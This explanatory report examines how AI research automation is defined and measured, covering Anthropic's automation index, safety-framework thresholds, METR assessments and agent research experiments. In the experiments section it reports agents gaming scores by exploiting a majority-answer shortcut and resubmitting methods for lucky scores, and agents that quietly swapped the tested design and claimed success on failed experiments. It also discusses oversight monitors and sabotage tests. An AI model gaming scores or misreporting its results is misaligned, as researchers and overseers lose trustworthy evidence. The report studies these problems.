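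Someone also has to set the goal. In her January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes nearly full automation in which human researchers still set broad goals, such as developing algorithms that learn from less data, and thousands of agents then work on each goal autonomously. This is a little hard to reconcile with firing the whole technical staff, which would presumably include those researchers. The 25% allowance may be large enough to cover the loss of their contribution, or executives might set the goals instead. But "build a better model" is a very different instruction from a list of twenty promising research directions. If A's progress falls from 80 to 60 without the list, whoever wrote it was doing a substantial part of the research.

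Checking results raises a similar problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that as AI does more of the work, people may shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. If AI proposes ten changes and a person picks the only one that works, that person has contributed a good deal. A person who can only halt a dangerous experiment contributes much less to progress, although that power may be extremely important.

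A company can't safely drop human checks just to pass the test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Cotra said that people can either check everything, which slows the work down, or let it run freely, which gives the AI systems the power to take over. Laboratory A might therefore make 80 without checks and 50 with them, and its owners might reasonably choose to keep the checks.

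Including physical work can turn a demanding standard for full autonomy into an almost impossible one. Toner and colleagues include designing and manufacturing better hardware in AI research, and they define full automation as AI driving the entire process. Eth and Davidson count only work done by remote workers. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which includes the chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems, and distinguishes adequacy, parity and supremacy for each. If nobody may replace a broken part in a data center, laboratory A's progress will eventually stop, however good its AI is at research.

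The last condition is how many successors must follow and how good they must be. Clark expects the first model shown to train its own successor to be smaller than frontier models, because those cost far more and depend on the work of many people. A single success could hide a decline. Laboratory A's current model might make progress of 80 while building its successor, but that successor might make progress of only 60 while building the next model.

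Small errors can also build up over many generations. Clark imagines a 99.9% accurate method for keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500, though almost none of this decline would be visible in a single successor.

### Ability, permission and practice

The definitions from Clark, Eth and Davidson, and Cunningham and colleagues concern only what an AI is able to do, not what a company permits it to do. An AI may be able to do all the research at a company that doesn't let it, and another company may let agents that rarely achieve anything start any experiment.

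Chan and colleagues propose different measurements for ability, permission and actual practice. Tests on research tasks give evidence of ability. To track permission, a company would list the actions its AI systems may take and the level of human approval, if any, each one needs. To track actual practice, it would record how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time and how much of its research budget goes to compute.

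Records of practice can mislead in both directions. Toner and colleagues point out that a company might sideline its researchers well before it changed its hiring and firing, so employment could look normal after AI had taken over most of the work. A company might also hand all its research over to AI too early. If laboratory B fired its staff tomorrow, AI would do 100% of the research, but progress would fall to a twentieth of its former rate.

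Permission may become the deciding factor if governments get involved. Import AI, Clark's newsletter, reported a statement from about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and cofounders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". If governments used such tools to hold companies back, anyone who looked only at what the AI did in practice would underestimate what it could do.

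### A sample specification

Here is one way to fix all eight conditions. AI has full autonomy at a company if, for a whole year, it could make at least 75% of the progress that the company would make with its technical staff and the same AI working together. Progress means growth in algorithmic efficiency on test tasks that outsiders choose and keep secret. The other terms are:

1. The staff have three months beforehand to write down what they know, and then they stop work.
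2. The company has the same total compute with and without its staff, and may not spend the saved salaries on more.
3. The AI may use any data that existed at the start, along with ordinary customer conversations. Nobody may write or grade training data to order.
4. People write one page of goals at the start and don't revise it.
5. People may halt the work or block a release for safety reasons, but they may not choose between candidate models or give technical advice. The company publishes every intervention.
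6. People may build, repair and power the computers.
7. The AI produces at least two successors in a row at the company's usual frontier scale. Each must be better than the last, and the first successor must do the work of building the second.

This test measures ability. A company could pass it and still forbid its AI to work this way, so whether the company allows such work and whether the AI does it in practice would need to be reported separately.

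Some of these terms could be abused. People could fit a lot of technical advice into a page of goals, or use a safety veto to choose the better model. Producing two successors also doesn't show that a third would follow. The 75% threshold is as arbitrary as Cotra's, and some people will reasonably refuse to call a laboratory fully autonomous if it passes with 76%, because it would still be losing almost a quarter of its progress.

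The test's biggest weakness is that nobody will actually run it. A leading company would have to give up its researchers for a year, probably to its competitors, to find out whether it needed them. If the AI failed, the company might never catch up. Even a company that took the risk would learn only how much progress its AI made alone. It would still have to estimate how much progress it would have made that year with its researchers.

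As a more practical substitute, Chan and colleagues recommend an experiment in which teams of AI alone, people alone, and people with AI all attempt the same research tasks. This would directly estimate $M$, $H$ and $T$, at least for those tasks. The results would depend on how skilled the people were, which tasks the organizers chose and how they let people and AI work together. Mixed teams tend to do better on long, ambiguous projects, and AI alone on well-defined tasks that are easy to divide up.

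Luck would also be a problem in close cases. Suppose that similar teams' results have a standard deviation of 20 points. With $n$ teams of each kind, the standard error of $M - 0.75\,T$ is $25/\sqrt{n}$. Laboratory A beats the pass mark by 5 points, so reducing the standard error to half that margin, 2.5 points, would take about 100 AI-only teams and 100 mixed teams. A handful of teams would be enough to show that laboratory B fails. But no company can give 200 teams a frontier training run each, so the experiment would have to use much smaller models, and success with those might not carry over to frontier models.

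## How do AI companies define and measure research automation?

AI companies measure research automation while their researchers are still working, because they can't halt human work for a year to see the effect. Some list the tasks that make up AI research and rate how much of each task AI does. Most also set thresholds in advance, such as AI matching a junior researcher or research progress doubling in speed, and check new models against them. The best-known figure came from Anthropic, which announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research.

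### A list of what AI researchers do

The scale behind that figure comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its task descriptions are too broad for measuring the automation of AI research. For example, the first task under the job closest to "AI researcher" is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

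Epoch AI therefore made its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times. It divided work that needs research taste especially finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it.

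It then rated each task from 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
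| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic uses these levels under the names AL0 to AL5, but its top level seems stricter. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. If somebody glances at the results once a week, the task might be a 5 for Epoch AI but only a 4 for Anthropic.

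### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. The first of these measurements is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company calls a prototype. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic made it:

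1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It sorted the tasks into 542 nodes, some broad and some narrow. The narrowest level has 378.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and what part AI played.
4. A separate Claude evaluator gave each one an automation level.
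5. Anthropic expressed the results as shares of its AI research.

In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude graded its own work, which could bias the measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Claude might overstate its role by taking credit for a task that a person repeatedly redirected in unrecorded conversations, or understate it by overlooking work that agents finished without leaving a message about it.

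Even an unbiased evaluator would overstate the share of work at AL4, because far more of the work is at AL3. Suppose the evaluator mistakes 10% of AL3 work for AL4 and 10% of AL4 work for AL3, and that exactly 90% of the work is at one of these two levels. If the true share at AL4 is $x$ percent, the measured share is $0.9x + 0.1(90 - x)$ percent. A measured share of 26% would then correspond to a true share of about 21%.

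Anthropic could check this fairly easily by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 400 tasks, the standard error on a share of 26% would be about two percentage points. It should also keep using the same evaluator, or have any new one re-rate the old records, since a later Claude might apply "leads" differently. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with their own data and outside validation. But if every company used its own model as the evaluator, some of the differences between their results would come from the evaluators.

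The result also depends on how tasks are weighted. If the 378 narrowest nodes counted equally, 26% would mean about 98 of them. Those 98 might take up 10% of staff time if Claude mostly leads on quick jobs, or 40% if it leads on long coding projects. Weighting tasks by hours would account for this difference, but would still give very little weight to a ten-minute decision that determines whether a month-long training run is worth doing.

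### When the tasks themselves change

Automation can also lower the index by changing which tasks exist. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarizing the main findings, which AI researchers may not need to write if they can share results another way. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally weighted tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If ten of those 26 become unnecessary, AI leads 16 out of 90, or 18%, even though people are still doing the same 74 tasks. If staff instead take on 30 new tasks supervising agents, the share falls to 20%.

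Comparisons over time have the same problem. If Anthropic rated February's work against the list it made from July's records, it left out any tasks people had stopped doing between the two months. Epoch AI raises the more radical possibility that future AI systems will make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss most of what mattered.

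People have nonetheless begun to extrapolate the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, who expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks something near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The two published figures for AL4 also fit other forecasts. If February's share is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 90% in about December 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points, in which the odds of AI leading a task grow at a constant rate, reaches 90% in about February 2027. Neither curve applies to AL5, for which the only measurement so far is zero.

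### A share of the work is not a speed

It is tempting to read 26% as a measure of how much faster the research is going. Suppose a project is a chain of tasks that staff do one after another. AI now does 26% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it instantly. Everything else takes as long as before. The project then needs 74% of its old time, so its speed goes up by a factor of

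$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35.$$

More generally, if AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI did its 26% ten times faster rather than instantly, the project would run 1.31 times as fast, so making the AI even faster would hardly help. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the project's speed, and 90% of it instantly to make the project ten times as fast.

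Anthropic's real speedup could be higher than 1.35, because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. Suppose the AL4 work now takes no time, the 64% of work at AL3 takes half as long, and the other 10% is unchanged. The project then needs 42% of its old time and runs about 2.4 times as fast. Speeding up the AL3 work alone would give a factor of 1.47, more than the 1.35 from the AL4 work alone.

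It isn't a lower limit either. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the fraction of work done by AI is a fairly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a team whose project takes 100 hours might have AI produce charts and extra tests that would have taken people another 35 hours, and that nobody would have bothered with before. AI then does 35 of the 135 hours' worth of work, or 26%, but the project finishes no sooner. The extra tests may or may not improve the result.

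Making staff faster may not speed up AI progress by the same amount, since experiments still need chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by making its staff more productive would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed with its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It interprets the estimate to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough.

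If the pace of progress is a constant power of how fast the staff work, that power, the elasticity, is $\ln 2/\ln 40 \approx 0.19$ on Anthropic's estimate and $\ln 2/\ln 5 \approx 0.43$ on the Redwood guess. A fivefold speedup in staff work would then raise the pace of progress by only 35% on Anthropic's estimate but double it on the Redwood guess. The automation index can't show which is right, because it measures who does the work rather than what the work produces.

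### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions those abilities would call for. Automated AI research is on the list at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the versions they published in 2025, all three companies defined it partly by comparison with human workers and partly by the rate of progress:

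| Framework | Compared with workers | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI can cause two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, in one year |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) | High: AI does as much for every researcher as a very good mid-career research engineer would as an assistant. Critical: AI is a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new generation of models takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, and this lasts for several months |
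| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3) | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI's "Critical" level applies if either of its two conditions holds.

Comparing AI with workers lets a company test a model before relying on it, by giving it the sort of work a junior researcher does. But the comparison doesn't determine how much faster progress would be, which depends partly on how many copies of the AI the company could run. The standards also differ widely, since a company could have a good AI assistant for every researcher long before AI could replace an entire Google team.

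Rates of progress are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to act on. A company can only observe a fast year after much of it has happened, and the cause might be new chips or a human researcher's good idea rather than AI automation. Companies' thresholds also differ a lot. A laboratory that doubled its rate of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's.

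Some researchers doubt that any such line can work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 remarked that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's entry-level researcher test fits that description well, since the result would give little information about how fast progress would be.

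### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Since Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in 2026, the debate has mostly been about acceleration. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it.

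Anthropic also checks for acceleration by measuring how fast its models' capabilities improve. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, reports that Anthropic found faster improvement when it evaluated Mythos in the spring and attributed it to human research. By the autumn, the company had changed its view of the size of the effect, though not necessarily of its cause. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

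METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

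Under the 2025 wording, that would depend on the baseline, the cause of the acceleration and the units. METR compared the past year with the period just before it, whereas Anthropic's threshold referred to the average for 2018 to 2024. If progress just before October 2025 was already 20% faster than that average, METR's 1.9 becomes about 2.3, which is above the threshold. METR also attributes a majority of the acceleration, but not all of it, to AI. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, it has raised the rate by a factor of only about 1.5 against METR's own baseline, and Anthropic might reasonably say that AI hasn't yet doubled the rate of progress. The units also differ, because the 2025 threshold used effective compute and METR used benchmark scores.

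Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied on the day METR published. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though the exact amount was hard to state. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

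### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company's public targets as job titles, a research intern and an automated researcher. OpenAI announced the intern on schedule. It now says it is "making strong progress" towards the automated researcher, which is planned for March 2028 and which it describes as a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

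Both targets are loosely defined by comparison with human workers. An intern normally works on problems chosen by other people, who also check the results, so an AI intern would fit best at level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale. A model that can "further progress" might do so alone or as part of a human team, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 target with a system well short of full autonomy. A system that greatly speeds up the human staff might still not count as a researcher.

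OpenAI has also published figures on its own research. Bodkin and colleagues list the measures it reports: productivity per contributor, the speed of experiments, how much researchers use coding agents and for what, how often the agents succeed, and how often a person has to intervene in tasks of different lengths. If people intervened half as often in day-long tasks as they did six months earlier, that would be evidence of growing autonomy, provided the tasks were equally hard and people were still paying attention.

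In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards, because people keep having to replace ordinary benchmarks as models master them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Perplexity could show that progress had sped up, but not whether AI was responsible.

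### What the companies could publish, and what they leave out

In March 2026, before either company had released these figures, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for research automation and its effects:

| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI performance on research tasks; 2. comparison of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams; 3. how often oversight catches an AI that researchers have told to sabotage the work; 4. tests for misaligned behavior; 5. yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
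| Surveys | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity; 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | 8. How researchers spend their time; 9. defects in AI-generated work, by level of oversight; 10. real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| The organization | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance; 12. division of compute among activities; 13. compute as a share of research spending; 14. what AI may do with and without human approval |

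None of these metrics is reliable alone. For example, if a company spends $2 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on its researchers, compute's share of spending (metric 13) is 67%. That share would rise to 80% if the company automated half of the researchers' jobs and saved $500 million, but also if it kept everybody and doubled its spending on compute. Headcount would distinguish the two cases, because it would fall only in the first. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say that a rise in AI's role in important decisions would be much more worrying for safety if defects in its work were rising too.

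They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive metrics, such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of compute and compute's share of spending. Governments would perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Outsiders can estimate headcount and some uses of compute from public sources. For the rest, they mostly depend on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on research tasks, since those help with marketing and recruiting, but say they may leave out weak ones.

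Companies also have reasons to hide strong results. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency and interviews with about 15 key staff, but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, especially if one thinks fast progress is dangerous. But outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion without being able to check the main reasons for it.

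According to the oversight figures that Anthropic does publish, people do little of the supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A second automated system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. These figures don't measure how much the monitors missed. To show that, Anthropic would need to publish something like metric 3, where researchers have an AI attempt sabotage and count how often the monitors catch it.

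The definition of AL4 has a similar gap. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. None of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI measures whether staff understand what their agents produce. OpenAI's intervention rate comes closest, but a person may step in because they found a flaw in an experiment or just because the output looks odd. Neither company has proposed a threshold at which any of these metrics would trigger limits.

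Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand their work. Independent auditors would pick an experiment or a piece of code and question the people responsible for it, who couldn't use AI during the meeting. If nobody could explain how it worked, the team would have to stop developing it until somebody could. No company has tried this yet. A pilot of 22 audits would take about three months and, if one in ten pieces of work would fail, would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. The audits would also make the automation index easier to interpret, because human approval of an output is a different kind of check when the person understands what the output does.

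## How much AI research can AI do today?

AI can already do a large part of AI research when people set the goal and a way to score progress, and sometimes it beats the people it competes with. It is worse at deciding what to work on and which results to believe. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on particular parts of research. The rest comes from attempts to measure how much faster researchers work with AI, which are much harder to interpret.

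### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

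As Anthropic acknowledges, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the figure of 52 doesn't mean that Claude can speed up Anthropic's real training runs by nearly that much. The comparison between models is more reliable, because all the models started from the same code.

METR tried something similar with code that people had already spent nearly two years improving. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, programmers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. For *Expenditure Horizon* (2026), METR had six AI models start from the code that set the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

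The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran the final code, because the models had only been picking out lucky runs.

A gain of 1.5% is hard to judge without knowing what it would cost to get the same gain from people. METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind every contribution. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human programmers would achieve the same improvement. For Opus 4.8 this was $3,300, so it would achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. With $10,000, people would have gained about 4%.

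The human price of a 1% improvement is very uncertain, and Opus 4.8's horizon depends heavily on it. The horizon would be $120 if that price were $1,000, and $14,400 if it were $10,000.

Even if an agent is better value than a person at $3,000, running it again doesn't produce the same gain twice. METR's explanation is that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, so they progress quickly at first and then run out. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the speedup. He did like one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load training data, which it found by measuring how long each step took.

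The test isn't entirely fair to the agents. The starting code already included some AI-made improvements, so other agents had already found some of the gains available. METR also tested the models alone, and a person working with one might do much better. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) credits AI agents with four recent records, out of 82 set by that April. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since METR's runs.

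### Whole projects with a fixed score

In a research project, somebody has to read the earlier work, think of a method, test it and decide what to try next. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents did all of this on a problem in AI safety.

The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% without any correct labels has recovered half of the gap.

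Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. In five days, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weaker model and the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

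That result is impressive, but the people were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, the people would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, so they could fit their methods to the test.

Some of them went further and exploited the scoring. On a set of math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could score well without solving the research problem it was supposed to be studying. The researchers therefore ran the main experiment on a dataset that was harder to exploit, and used math and coding to check whether the methods worked elsewhere. Of two methods they checked, the better one worked on both math and coding, but the other failed on coding.

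Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they set the method up badly, and they tried only one, so this is weak evidence that the ideas can't transfer. But nobody has yet shown that they do.

In a later and broader experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and making things up, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the score and tried again. A method was disqualified if it made the model noticeably worse at math, general knowledge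 or following instructions.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results for all ten behaviors on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they kept working on larger models. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier experiment, though the largest models in this part of the study had only 14 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors for which people proposed any, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behavior. Some of the agents' advantage is luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error with a standard deviation of 3 points,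 the highest scorer would look about 8 points better than it really was.

More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did only about as well as agents that chose their own direction. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, agents did much better when people gave each of them a different direction. Without this guidance, they all settled on a few approaches. The difference may come from the models, the problems or how the agents shared their results, but the two experiments can't show which.

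Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to do part of the post-training of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is fairly close to what people mean by AI building its successor, but it was a small part of the job, because Sonnet 5 could only create training data and the audit covered only the ten behaviors the training was meant to fix.

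In the main experiments, a monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Choosing what to try next

Research taste is harder to test because there is often no agreed right answer. Anthropic took 129 moments from its records of real research sessions in which a person working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better next step.

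Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Since all the models were tested on the same moments, this is decent evidence that they are getting better, although the difference is only about 17 moments.

This result is not evidence that Mythos has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose the moments because the person had made a mistake, so the model only had to avoid a choice already known to be bad. The judge also knew how badly the person's idea had worked out, while nobody had tried the model's idea. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

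The two results can be combined. If people choose badly in a fraction $f$ of moments and well in the rest, the model wins a share of

$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f).$$

That is more than half only if $f$ is above about 68%, so Mythos would be the better guide overall only if Anthropic's researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

Another test measures how well models judge whole research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The test uses 92 pairs in which one proposal clearly scored higher and the researchers were confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favorite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

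With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points in either direction. Most models did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement with one another was only 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had written little reasoning text and had no web search. Both the people and the model may therefore have fallen short of their best judgment. *TastyBench*, another attempt to test research taste, asked models to predict which papers would collect citations fastest. The models did badly, but its developers suspect that citations are a poor measure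 of taste.

### Research without a fixed score

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes how the small AI company Lossfunk tried to leave almost the whole research process to AI. Six agents came up with ideas, planned experiments, evaluated the results and outlined a paper, while Claude Code wrote the programs. Three of the four attempts failed.

Bad code was not the main reason the agents failed. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to combine two complicated planning methods. Training was slow, and the agent hit a time limit after completing 1% of it. It then replaced the whole design with a simpler standard method, which it described as more efficient. The new program might have run well, but it no longer tested the original idea. Agents also forgot earlier decisions and claimed success when an experiment had plainly failed.

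The fourth attempt produced a paper showing that a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards could fail. A conference that required the first author to be an AI accepted it and 47 of the other 253 submissions. Trehan and Chopra rated the experiments and writing as at least 95% AI work. But people chose which ideas to pursue, after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired those ideas. People also usually decided when to give up on an experiment, and they toned down the paper's claims.

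These attempts used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models no newer than Opus 4.1, which made no real progress in METR's NanoGPT test either. Today's models would probably finish more of the experiments. It is less clear whether they would be better at noticing that an experiment no longer tests the original idea, because that is harder to check for than a completed program.

### How much faster do researchers work?

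In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people may not have thought carefully about the question.

METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers, academics and founders, between February and April. The median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR asked mainly about the value of respondents' work rather than its speed. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but if the display is only slightly useful, the gain in value is much smaller than the gain in speed. Respondents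 also had different jobs and tools from Anthropic's staff, so both medians could be right.

Such estimates may well be unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers and found that using AI made their tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had thought AI was making them faster.

That result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. When METR later tried to repeat the trial, developers from the first one took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that it didn't trust these figures either.

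The main problem was that many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Others may have stayed away because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Conffab also quotes METR as saying that it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI makes half of developers' tasks three times as fast and the other half only 5% faster. If developers keep the first half out of the trial, the trial will measure a speedup of only 5%.

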